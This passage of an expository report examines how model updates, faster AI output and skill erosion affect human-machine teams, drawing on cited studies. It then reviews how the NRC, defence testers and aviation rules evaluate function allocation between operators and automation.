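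An update usually comes with a version number, so an evaluator knows when to retest. The other three changes happen gradually and without notice. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that copies of a model that learn at different sites can diverge from each other and from their own earlier versions. It also warns that a newer version is not necessarily better, since extra training data can lower a model's accuracy, overall or for the group it serves worst.

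### A better machine in a worse team

An update can make a team perform worse even when it improves the machine. In an invented example, a computer plans the path for 100 descents and gets ten wrong, always because of a strong tailwind. The pilot has learned to distrust the computer's path in a tailwind and catches nine of the ten errors. The developer then releases an update that handles tailwinds correctly but makes six errors of kinds the pilot has never seen. The pilot catches two of these, so four errors go uncaught, compared with one before the update.

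| Per 100 descents (invented figures) | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Computer's errors | 10 | 6 |
| Errors the pilot catches | 9 | 2 |
| Errors the team makes | 1 | 4 |

The computer makes 40% fewer errors than before, but the team of pilot and computer makes four times as many. To keep the team at one error, the pilot would have to catch five of the computer's six. Learning to do this could take a long time, because a pilot who flies 20 descents a month would encounter about one error a month and can't learn from the ones that go unnoticed.

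The airline's records might make the update look like a success. If the airline counts how often pilots correct the computer, the count falls from nine to two and leaves out the four errors nobody caught. An adaptive scheme that uses fewer corrections as a sign of reliability would then give the computer more of the work.

### Experiments with updated models

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, produced this effect with online workers who decided whether objects were defective. An AI system named Marvin advised them and was right 80% of the time. The researchers assigned the correct answers at random, so workers couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves, but they could learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. Workers who accepted Marvin's advice earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong.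 They could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing.

Halfway through the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers the update only removed errors, so that Marvin now failed on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. For others it also introduced new errors. Workers did better when the update only removed errors, but those who faced new errors did worse than workers who kept the old, less accurate Marvin.

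The payments help to explain why. A worker who knew exactly when Marvin was wrong could earn an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it, while one who accepted everything would average nothing before and 1 cent after. Knowing Marvin's weaknesses was therefore worth far more than the extra accuracy. The effect may be smaller for professionals, because a pilot, for example, can sometimes see that a path is wrong without knowing when the computer tends to err.

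Bansal and colleagues also defined a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. They trained models on 200 records and again on 5,000 to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults. The larger training set always improved the models, but compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%. Few real updates increase the training data 25-fold, so most updates probably introduce fewer errors in cases the old version got right.

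A high score also does not guarantee that the operator will catch the new errors, because it measures only how often they occur. If all six new errors in the invented example are on descents the old version planned correctly, the new version still gets 84 of those 90 right, a score of 93%.

Developers can train a model to be more compatible by minimising

*L*′ = *L* + *λD*

where *L* is the usual penalty for errors, *D* is an extra penalty for errors on cases the old version got right, and *λ* sets how much compatibility matters. Bansal and colleagues found that they could often gain some compatibility at little cost in accuracy, but that further gains cost more. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, tailored the penalty to individual users. This improved the trade-off by about 20% on average and by up to 300% for certain users.

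Language models also lose some abilities when developers update them. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates to small open models released between 2023 and 2025. Each update raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. But on one set of programming problems, the old versions solved between 43 and 125, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of those its predecessor had solved. These rates may not apply to today's much stronger models, but they show that a large average gain can hide many new errors.

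The effect of a model update also depends on how the model is prompted. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Minor updates tended to change fewer judgments than major ones, but nearly all the model families lost many more correct judgments with one way of prompting than with another. An evaluator should therefore retest with the prompts that operators will use, and again if those prompts change.

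### Whether people notice a bad update

In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat tested whether people can recognise a harmful update when they see both versions. The 280 participants watched a software agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid, and corrected its moves. The software then offered a replacement that matched their corrections more closely. Most participants saw the old and new agents side by side before choosing between them.

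Some people saw both agents on the layout they had just corrected. When the new agent was worse across a set of 18 layouts, these people chose correctly 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. Others saw a layout on which the two agents' scores differed most, and they chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Both groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, so asking operators whether a briefing was helpful would not have revealed the difference.

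An airline could apply this in a briefing that shows pilots the situations in which the new software behaves most differently from the old, instead of replaying familiar flights. The study's participants were not experts and the task was simple, so the airline would need to test the briefing with pilots.

Without a good demonstration, people have to learn from experience. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI help with grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 tasks, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. The estimate did not change in 67.3% of cases.

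That doesn't prove that people had stopped learning. Suppose someone expects the AI to be right 90% of the time and holds this belief as firmly as if it were based on ten earlier cases. By the standard rule for updating beliefs, one success should raise the estimate only to 91%, while one failure should lower it to 82%. Many people would not bother to report a one-point change. Biswas and colleagues give rounding as one possible explanation, and found that people were more likely to change their estimates when the outcome was more surprising.

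When a system is retested after an update, a trust rating is a poor sign that operators have adapted to the change. A single rating also can't show whether a pilot, for example, has stopped worrying about tailwinds and started checking for the new errors. Evaluators should record what operators check and which errors they catch.

Beliefs about the error rate can strongly affect how much people check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes reviews of drafts that were wrong 30% of the time. When the reviewer knew the true rate, they looked up at least one figure in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When told the rate was 3%, they looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. The reviewer corrected the relevant line every time they looked it up, so the failures came from too little checking, not from an inability to spot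 the error. Trained operators may react less strongly, but announcing that an update is "more accurate" could also reduce their checking, so a test should include whatever announcement operators will receive.

### When faster output changes the person's job

A machine can also change the person's job by working faster, even if it makes the same errors as before. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer within a year.

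The company reached the goal in the tenth month. Total volume rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing changes grew only by a factor of 1.5, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
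| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, while the total number of changes roughly tripled. If both comparisons start from the same months, about nine times as many changes went in without human review. Part of this shift was the company's choice, because late in the period it began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Reviewers also adapted on their own. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

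He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. But these measures don't capture incidents or hard-to-maintain code, and the study covers one company with generous AI budgets. The study gives much stronger evidence that the human share of the work changed than that the change was harmless.

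Suppose an evaluator had approved the original division, in which AI helps to write code and people review it, at 21 changes per developer. That approval would be little evidence that the same division is acceptable at 44 changes per developer. Evaluators should therefore include the highest workload tested in any approval, and a higher workload should trigger a retest.

The timing of the test also matters. Developers' output rose by only about 12% when they started using AI. It kept growing as they used the tools more, and He and colleagues' main estimate of the eventual gain is 46%. A trial in the first month would have missed most of the extra load on reviewers.

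Three new AI models also came out during the study. AI users did not gain significantly more than non-users after any of the releases, but too few developers still worked without AI for He and colleagues to separate the effect of better models from that of practice. An evaluator who controls the test can separate these effects by having both new and experienced users try the old and new versions.

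### Skill as an outcome of the allocation

When a machine takes over a function, people get less practice at it, which is one of Bainbridge's ironies of automation. In *The generative paradox*, Trifonov and Levit (2026) propose that designers judge an allocation by the skill it builds or erodes as well as by the team's current performance. They call this developmental function allocation.

They divide skill into understanding the work, justifying decisions, noticing errors, recovering from failures and adapting to new conditions. A person may keep some of these abilities and lose others. They would also record separately whether the person has the authority and the opportunity to use the skill, because a pilot who can spot an error may not be permitted to override the computer.

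To measure the effect, the evaluator chooses a skill people need to keep, such as replanning a descent when the aircraft can't meet a restriction. The evaluator randomly assigns people either to attempt the task before seeing the machine's answer or to see the answer first. After a delay, everyone does a new version of the task without help. The comparison should include people who did not finish the training, because leaving them out could make the harder method look better than it is.

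Trifonov and Levit collected no data of their own, and the experiments they cite had mixed results. In four experiments with 3,562 people, AI improved their work while they used it, but the improvement did not consistently last when they worked alone. Unrestricted AI help with mathematics lowered students' later performance when they worked without it, though a more restrictive tutor largely prevented this. In university physics, a carefully designed AI tutor produced large learning gains.

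Most of this evidence shows that help can stop people from learning a new skill, which is different from losing one they already had. Trifonov and Levit make the same distinction and say the two effects need different comparisons. To test for skill loss in experienced pilots, an evaluator would have to measure their manual skill before the automation arrives and again months later, and compare them with a group that kept flying by hand. The National Academies cite a 2016 study as evidence that periods of manual control help people keep their skills.

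Software that reallocates work could make the loss of skill worse. The objective function in the previous section counts time, workload and quality, but not practice. If the computer is slightly better at a function, the software keeps assigning that function to the computer. The pilot's skill then declines, which widens the gap and makes the software even less likely to give the function back.

A designer could add a reward for practice to the formula, but would have to decide how many seconds of delay to accept today for a more skilled pilot next year. A minimum amount of practice is easier to set and check. For example, each pilot might fly one descent in ten by hand, in calm conditions. Performance on those flights would be slightly worse, and the evaluator would still have to find out whether one in ten is enough.

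### Five ways to limit the damage

Freezing the model keeps the machine's test results valid as long as its working conditions stay the same, but they rarely do. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) reject a general halt to updates because a frozen model gradually stops fitting the world around it. Freezing also means the team gives up any improvements. Operators go on learning and forgetting, so they need retesting even if the software never changes.

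Another approach is to agree in advance which changes a developer may make. Ferrario and Hatherley describe the US Food and Drug Administration's framework for medical software that uses machine learning. It centres on a predetermined change control plan, which sets out the changes the developer expects to make and how it will make them while keeping the device safe and effective. The developer also monitors how the device performs in use. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires a new assessment of a high-risk system if the original assessment did not foresee a change and the change affects the system's intended purpose or its compliance with the law.

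Such a plan takes a lot of work to prepare, and useful changes that nobody foresaw have to wait. Ferrario and Hatherley also point out that a permitted change may still alter how far users should rely on the system. In the invented example, a plan that required the computer to be at least 90% accurate would allow the update that quadrupled the team's errors. The plan should therefore limit the team's errors too. It should also compare each version with both the original and the previous version, or ten updates that each lose one percentage point could lose ten in total.

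A regression test checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. Running one on the whole team, with operators using both versions, would detect the problem directly, but it would take almost 400 hours in the simulator for every update. An evaluator needs about 425 descents with each version, at 28 minutes each, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a team error rate of 1% from one of 4%.

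Running the new software on recorded cases first, then testing operators only on the cases where its answers differ from the old version's, takes less work. About 15 errors from each version would usually be enough to distinguish a pilot who catches 90% of them from one who catches a third. The evaluator should hide the errors among many correct answers, since *Counting the Bandages* warns that planted errors can make detection look better than it is.

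Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*, tested a similar shortcut without human operators. They studied small programs that choose which parts of a screenshot an AI model looks at before it clicks. Fully re-evaluating a program on a new model takes two to four requests per task. The shortcut, showing the new model the views its predecessor chose, takes one request per task and led to decisions at least as good as those from partial re-evaluations that used more requests. But neither of the two model changes clearly made a helpful program harmful, so the experiment could not show whether the shortcut would detect such a change.

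Replaying a recorded flight is also a limited test of new software, because the recording contains the pilot's responses to the old software. Once the new software does something different, the pilot would respond differently too, so the rest of the recording no longer applies.

A staged release gives the update to a small group first, which limits the harm if it goes wrong, but pilots who move between aircraft have to remember which version each one has. Evidence also builds up slowly, because at 50 handovers a day the first group would need 60 days to reach 3,000. With monthly updates, the next version would arrive before then. Developers should pick the group at random instead of asking for volunteers, who may differ from other users. In the study by He and colleagues, the earliest users of AI were already far more productive than their coworkers before they adopted it. Even if it is well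 chosen, the first group will not reveal a loss of skill that takes a year to develop.

The last option is to monitor the team in use and go back to an earlier allocation or model if results get worse. This requires independent audits, because operators can't report the errors they missed. The number of audits is calculated the same way as for handovers. A team that can accept an error rate of 2% needs about 150 consecutive error-free audits before it drops human review, according to the rule in *Counting the Bandages*. The team should restart the count after an update.

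*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* reports that returning to the old model after a successful upgrade can also do harm, losing many more correct judgments than the upgrade did. Sheng and Lu tried sending only the riskiest 10% of cases to the old model. Of the three updates they highlight, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. A fallback to human control depends on manual skill that the automation may have eroded, so the evaluator has to retest the fallback allocation along with the normal one.

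Each of these remedies leaves a gap, so a sensible scheme would combine several. A plan agreed in advance could limit what changes, a short team test before each release could cover the cases where the old and new versions differ, and regular checks of operators' manual performance could detect lost skill.

### Engineering bounded learning in advance

Designers can still settle an allocation ahead of time if they limit what the computer can learn, because they can then test across the full range of its possible behavior. Suppose the computer learns when each pilot prefers to take over the altitude targets, but can only set the takeover threshold between 200 and 400 feet off the path. An evaluator can test both ends of that range and several points between them, and the threshold will stay within the range whatever the computer later learns.

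The agents in the experiment by Solomon and colleagues learned in this bounded way, since the software could only choose from six agents that the researchers had trained beforehand. With 18 layouts, the researchers could have scored all 108 combinations of agent and layout before anyone gave feedback. Even so, about 35% of updates in the group that received them automatically brought no improvement across the layouts. Designers could have identified those updates in advance and blocked them.

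The National Academies suggest studying the use of "plays", prepared patterns of behaviour from which an operator can choose. Plays could restrict what a system learns and make its new behaviour easier to compare with an earlier baseline. As of 2022, nobody had combined them with more advanced AI based on deep learning.

A large language model is harder to bound, because nobody can list everything it might do. Designers can instead restrict its actions with separate software that does not learn. That software could prevent the model from taking over certain functions, or require it to hand control back under set conditions. These restrictions limit how much harm an error can do, but the model can still make unfamiliar errors within its permitted functions, so the team needs to test it after each update. Tight limits also reduce the benefit of learning.

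Designers can't restrict what pilots learn or forget, but they can test how it affects the allocation. An evaluator could try each permitted setting with pilots who flew by hand last week and with pilots who have not done so for six months. If the allocation works only with the first group, recent practice becomes one of its boundary conditions, and the switching rule must not depend on a pilot who has gone too long without flying by hand.

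## What regulators and test bodies accept as evidence

Before a new nuclear plant can operate in the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to judge its design, including the division of work between operators and automation. NRC staff have written guidance on reviewing function allocation, which works reasonably well for a fixed division of work but is much less useful for judging a rule that switches work between operators and automation.

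The main document is NUREG-0711, the NRC's guide to reviewing how well a plant's design suits the people who will run it. The current edition, from 2012, has 12 elements. One covers both functional requirements analysis, which identifies what the plant must be able to do to stay safe, and function allocation. Later elements cover staffing, displays, procedures and training. The tenth is verification and validation, in which crews work through scenarios in a simulator, and the last is monitoring how people perform once the plant is running. Applicants therefore claim in one part of the application that an operator can perform a function and report the test of that claim in another, so the reviewer has to connect the two.

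### A review file for one accident

*What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, a set of slides by NRC researcher Dickerson, lists what the staff look for in an applicant's function allocation. The applicant has to explain its method, set out the plant's functions as a hierarchy, and state who does what, and how. It also has to describe the levels of automation, consider each person's whole job, and show that it revised the allocation as the design developed. The reviewer then asks whether the allocation meets the plant's safety and operating objectives.

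To explain why it assigned a function to a person or a machine, the applicant first asks whether safety requires complete automation and whether it is achievable. If safety requires complete automation but engineers can't achieve it, the applicant automates everything it can. If safety doesn't require it, the applicant first determines which functions people must perform. It can then automate all the others, only those a machine would do better, or none.

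The NRC staff use the example of a ruptured tube in a steam generator. Hot water from the reactor flows through thin tubes in the generator and boils the separate water around them. If a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks to the steam side, and the operator has to isolate that generator quickly. The division of work in the table comes from the NRC example, but the reasons and tests are illustrative.

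| Safety function | Who or what performs it | Reason | How the applicant could test the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down the reactor | Automatic protection system, with the operator as backup | Automation responds faster and does not get distracted | Test the protection system, then run simulator trials in which it fails and the operator has to notice |
| Isolate the damaged generator | Operator, following a procedure | The operator can check that the right generator is being isolated | Time crews on a full simulator, including crews that are short of a member |
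| Keep the core cool | Natural circulation, in which differences in temperature move the water | It needs no pump and no action by the operator | Analyse and measure the flow, and check after maintenance that no valve is blocking it |

Neither a person nor a computer performs the function in the third row, which would have looked odd in an allocation from the 1980s. Many new reactor designs rely on physical effects instead. An inherent safety characteristic removes a hazard through the properties of the reactor or its materials, as when a nuclear reaction slows because the fuel gets hotter. A passive safety feature works through gravity or another natural force, but it is still equipment, so a mistake in building or maintaining it can stop it from working.

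Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, an article by NRC staff with almost the same title as the slides, draw this distinction between passive features and inherent characteristics but apply it inconsistently. They give natural circulation as an example of a force that passive features use, then call it an inherent characteristic in the tube rupture example. The label affects the evidence because, if an applicant calls the cooling inherent, a reviewer may not think to ask about a valve that someone left closed.

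The guidance's wording can also hide a mismatch between authority and responsibility. *Updating the Function Allocation Technical Bases and Regulatory Guidance* (2025) quotes the guidance's definition of function allocation as assigning "responsibility for accomplishing functions" to personnel, automation or both. An applicant could follow that definition and record only whether a person or automation closes each valve. If automation closes a valve but the operator is still answerable for the result, the file should also describe how the operator monitors it.

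### The 1983 basis and the new rule

The function allocation method in NUREG-0711 is much older than the document. Its main technical basis is a literature review by Price, Maisano and Van Cott, which NRC staff date to 1983 in their text and 1982 in their reference list. It also draws on the 1983 report that set out Price's decision matrix. According to Dickerson's slides, the review criteria rely mainly on research and standards from the 1980s and 1990s, which examined methods from 1951 to 1982.

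Age alone does not make the criteria wrong. Dickerson says the methods do "not necessarily" need to change, because a more capable machine can take on different tasks, but a designer still compares it with a person in the same way. The article, however, describes a fundamental gap in methods that treat people, automation and passive equipment as separate categories. The two positions are compatible for a fixed allocation to an AI system, but harder to reconcile for a plant in which automation, operators and natural forces all contribute to one function and the mix changes during an accident.

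The NRC has made function allocation a legal requirement for some new plants. It published its rule for advanced reactors, Part 53, on March 30, 2026 as *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), and the rule took effect on April 29. *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), from the law firm K&L Gates, explains that companies can use Part 53 or the older licensing routes.

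Section 53.730 of the rule (eCFR, *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*) requires a functional requirements analysis and a function allocation. The allocation must describe how the plant assigns its safety functions to human action, automation, active or passive safety features, and inherent characteristics. A separate concept of operations must describe the roles of people and automation, and how the plant will manage normal operation, emergencies and modifications.

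The section does not prescribe a method or a pass mark, and it does not mention changing the allocation during operation. But it requires that licensed operators always be able to start a reactor shutdown immediately from wherever they are working, so switching software must never take that function away from them.

Part 53 requires more proof about equipment than about how work is divided between humans and automation, which applicants mostly have to describe. Under section 53.440, *Design requirements* in the eCFR, an applicant must demonstrate that each required safety feature meets its criteria, using analysis, test programmes, prototypes, operating experience or a combination of these. The applicant must also consider how the features affect each other under all the conditions they will face in the plant's lifetime.

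The difference is smaller than it appears, because the applicant must also evaluate how the design and human actions together achieve safety. If a plant depends on its operators to limit an accident, human factors analyses and assessments must support the proposed staffing. But the rule doesn't specify whether a paper analysis is enough or the applicant must test handovers with crews. An applicant with an adaptive scheme would be wise to meet the standard for equipment and treat the switching rule as a safety feature that must work in every condition where it could act.

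The requirements may change. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, reported in July that the NRC had proposed a further 553-page revision of its licensing rules. Another final rule from the NRC lets applicants use earlier Energy Department or Department of War authorisations of demonstration reactors to help show that a design performs its safety functions. This could shorten the review of a cooling system that has already worked in a demonstration reactor. An earlier authorisation would be weak evidence for a rule that switches functions between crew and automation, unless the demonstration used the same rule with similar crews and displays.

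### Where the guidance runs out

In 2022 Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes assessed for the NRC whether its existing guidance was good enough for reviewing adaptive automation. Dickerson and colleagues report that the three found the guidance sufficient for some aspects, such as monitoring the automation and detecting its failures, but insufficient for the configurations a system can adopt, the conditions that trigger a change, and operators' changing roles.

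The tube rupture shows why a reviewer needs help with all of these. Dickerson and colleagues suggest that automation could take over the isolation steps while the operator concentrates on decisions. Suppose the steps are stopping the main feedwater, closing the main steam valve, closing the drains, and redirecting the backup feedwater. If either the operator or the automation can perform each step, there are 16 configurations and 240 possible changes between them. If all four steps must be reassigned together, there are two configurations and two changes. The second design is far easier to test, but existing guidance gives a reviewer little basis for requiring it.

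A trigger might hand control to the automation if the operator has not started responding within a set time. A short limit would interrupt careful operators who are still checking which generator is leaking, while a long one would let more radioactive water escape. The reviewer needs the spread of times real crews take, not only the average, to judge whether the limit separates slow crews from those that have missed the problem.

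When automation takes over a task partway through, the operator switches from performing the steps to supervising them. A valve may be half closed at that point. The existing guidance can help a reviewer check that the display shows the valve's position, but it doesn't settle whether the operator should finish closing it or what happens if the operator and the automation both act. For now, an applicant has to propose its own tests of these handovers and persuade the reviewer that they are adequate.

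### What 123 papers gave the regulator

NRC staff searched the research literature to see whether better methods had appeared since 1983. Dickerson and colleagues tested 67 search terms and used 64 of them in three databases. After removing duplicates, they had 8,729 sources. Screening the titles left 2,088, screening the abstracts left 638, and reading the texts left 123. Two reviewers independently judged each abstract.

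| Type of method | Share of the 123 papers | Number | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualitative | 39.0% | 48 | Describes allocations in words or levels, often early in design |
| Quantitative | 24.4% | 30 | Uses measurements or simulation, often to trigger changes |
| Mixed | 26.8% | 33 | Combines levels of automation with performance data |
| Not specified | 9.8% | 12 | |

Quantitative methods first appeared about five years after qualitative ones, but the type of method was essentially uncorrelated with year of publication (0.04), so the field has not moved steadily from description to measurement. This is a problem for dynamic allocation, which needs a quantitative or mixed method, as Dickerson points out in the slides, because software cannot detect a threshold that nobody has expressed as a number.

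To keep the work manageable, the team excluded the results of any search term that returned more than 1,000 sources, and they name function allocation and levels of automation as topics that broad. They tried to recover what they had missed by checking the reference lists of the papers they had found. This turned up 44 more papers that met their criteria, equal to more than a third of the final total.

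They also say that they left out driving research because its tasks differ too much from running a reactor, although at least two of the 123 papers concern automated vehicles. That reason is sound for choosing an allocation but less convincing for handovers, since a driver who has stopped watching the road and an operator who has stopped watching a gauge have a similar problem when the automation stops.

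Dickerson and colleagues report that 111 of the papers discussed how to keep people involved, and that all 111 argued, with evidence, for dynamic over static allocation. Most favored adaptable automation, and most recommended a moderate level of automation, at which the machine either waits for approval or gives the person time to object.

The review accepted theoretical and conceptual papers as well as experiments, so a regulator should not read its count of 111 as 111 successful tests. Its 123 papers include Dekker and Woods's essay against dividing work by lists, and the optimisation framework by Byeon and colleagues, which used a simulated person. They do not include the experiments by Bailey and colleagues, in which using brain activity to time changes in allocation brought no significant gain in performance. The review counts researchers' recommendations and does not calculate the size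 of the benefit, so a regulator cannot use it to estimate how much improvement to expect from switching in a control room.

### Cheaper simulators and language models

For future work, Dickerson and colleagues favour simplified control-room simulators that run on ordinary computers, such as Rancor, which can represent different levels of automation. A companion program, HUNTER, simulates operators and can quickly generate large amounts of artificial performance data. With these tools, designers could try many allocations before booking a full simulator and a licensed crew.

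People who are not operators can take part in tests on these simulators because the tasks rely only on practised skills or written rules, such as closing a valve when a procedure calls for it. Dickerson and colleagues argue that novices and operators perform these tasks in the same way, so the results should also apply to operators. That makes the approach promising for comparing how long tasks take, or how often people skip a step, under different allocations. It can't test an operator's ability to work out what is wrong when no procedure fits, which is when a handover from automation is likely to be hardest. An applicant could reasonably use novices to reject poor allocations, but should test the remaining ones with crews who know the plant.

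The article's abstract also proposes using large language models to improve allocation methods, but the article never explains how. The closest evidence comes from human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely people are to make particular errors. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, experts reviewed analyses produced by language models and found that the models mixed up concepts from different methods, left out required steps of the task analysis and identified human failures inadequately. The models showed promise for generating scenarios and doing preliminary work.

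Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but generating scenarios is still the safer use. A reviewer can easily discard an unrealistic accident, but could overlook a human failure that the model left out. For example, a model could propose hundreds of combinations of faults during a tube rupture, and specialists could choose the ones that are hardest for the switching rule to handle.

### How the military measures a team

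Defence testers start from the team's behaviour instead of the applicant's design process. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government, prepared *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) for the Pentagon's office of operational testing. Its framework sorts measures into capability (what the team can do before the test), interaction (how its members work together) and performance (what they achieve).

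Wojton and colleagues insist that mission outcomes alone are not enough. Their example is a drone that searches a collapsed building, a robot that pulls out survivors and a medic who treats them. Suppose the team rescues everyone in 20 trials, but in eight of them only because the medic noticed that the robot had gone to the wrong place. The success rate would be 100%, but the team would still have a serious weakness, because a busier medic might not catch the robot's mistake.

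Several of their measures apply directly to changes of control. The last column below adapts them to the tube rupture.

| Measure | What it covers | What an evaluator could record |
|---|---|---|
| Role clarity and adaptability | Whether members know their duties and limits, and can adjust them when necessary | Operators' answers, at unannounced moments, about who is closing which valve |
| Agency shifting | How and when roles and control change, and how the team adapts | Time from a change of control to the operator's next correct action |
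| Workload transfer | The movement of tasks from some members to others | Which steps change hands, and how long each one waits |
| Intervention | How much members interfere with each other's actions | How often the operator reverses an automatic step, and how often the operator is right |

Wojton and colleagues cite research in which some intervention improved a team's performance and too much harmed it. An evaluator therefore has to check whether each intervention corrected an error, because the number of interventions alone doesn't show whether the operator was watchful or confused.

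The framework covers much of what the NRC's guidance lacks, because it treats changing roles as something to measure. But it consists mainly of definitions and does not specify how quickly a team should adapt to a change of control, how many changes to test or what result would be unacceptable. Wojton and colleagues wrote in 2021 that human-machine teams had never undergone formal test and evaluation, and they left machines that learn and longer missions to future work. A nuclear applicant could use the measures but would have to justify its own limits, for example based on the time available before a leak becomes dangerous.

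Aviation has a narrower requirement that is easier to test. Under section 25.1329 of the US airworthiness rules for large aircraft, an autopilot must not create a potential hazard when a pilot overrides it by force, and its disengagement must trigger a visual and an audible warning. The first condition addresses the kind of conflict between pilot and autopilot that preceded the crash at Nagoya. Evaluators can test it by having pilots push against the autopilot in each mode. The rule covers how a pilot takes back control, so it would not help evaluate software that determines when to take over the altitude targets.

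### Whether the methods give repeatable and accurate answers

In 2022 the National Academies found too few methods for designing the detailed interaction between people and machines. They also found a lack of models that predict how a team will perform, both in routine work and when something fails. Designers have gained several tools since then, including IJtsma and Hargis's toolkit and Jalaeian and colleagues' design rules. *Demonstration and Evaluation of the Human-Technology Integration Function Allocation Methodology* (Kovesdi, Hunton and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of another method, this one for existing reactors, whose owners want automation to reduce operating costs.

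Progress on prediction has been slower. The best comparison of predictions with human results, by Ma and colleagues, confirmed the relative effects of different allocations in one spaceflight task but did not cover a change of allocation during the task. Reviewers still have no general model that could predict how often a crew will mishandle a change from a description of the switching rule.

Dickerson's slides include a human readiness scale that can be used to rank the available evidence. It runs from basic principles at level 1 to successful use, with systematic monitoring of people's performance, at level 9. Modelling and tests of isolated tasks belong to level 4, and realistic simulation of the whole job to level 6. Level 7 requires tests of the actual hardware and software in their operating environment, with representative users. Johnson's simulated descents and most of the student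 experiments on switching would support a design at about level 4, which is a reasonable basis for developing it further but not for approving it.

The ground-collision system in Air Force fighters is adaptive automation already in regular service. The National Academies credit it with saving several lives, though they warn that it may make pilots complacent. Its success depends on an unusually clear trigger. When an aircraft is about to hit the ground, almost any delay in taking control is worse than an unnecessary takeover. A rule that reassigns work when an operator seems busy has no such clear trigger, so the collision system's record is poor evidence for it.

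A reviewer should also ask whether a second team of analysts would have reached the same allocation. There appears to be no published study in which independent teams apply the same allocation method to the same job and compare their results. Of the 123 papers in the NRC review, only two, from 1997 and 2001, are titled as assessments or comparisons of methods.

Such a study would be cheap, but the result would need careful reading. Suppose two analysts each divide 100 functions between operators and automation, and agree on 80. If both give 70% of the functions to automation, they would agree on 58 by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, removes this effect:

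κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

The analysts achieved only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The reviewer should then look at the 20 functions on which they disagreed. If these are mostly routine, the applicant can choose either allocation. If they include isolating a damaged steam generator, an important decision depends on which analyst made it.

There appears to be no published case in which designers recorded their predictions for a dynamic allocation and later checked them against years of service. The NRC could require this in two parts of its framework. NUREG-0711 ends with monitoring of human performance, and Part 53 requires a programme for evaluating and applying operating experience. An applicant could state in its file how often it expects control to change, how long it expects operators to take to respond and how often it expects them to reverse the automation,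 then report the actual figures each year.

This would work for routine changes of control but not for rare accidents. The United States has 94 operating reactors. If each had an accident once in 100 years on average, the whole fleet would have about one a year, in control rooms that differ from each other. A plant could learn more from changes of control during routine power adjustments, which happen often enough to reveal a wrong prediction within months. For accidents, the reviewer would still have to rely on crews in a simulator.
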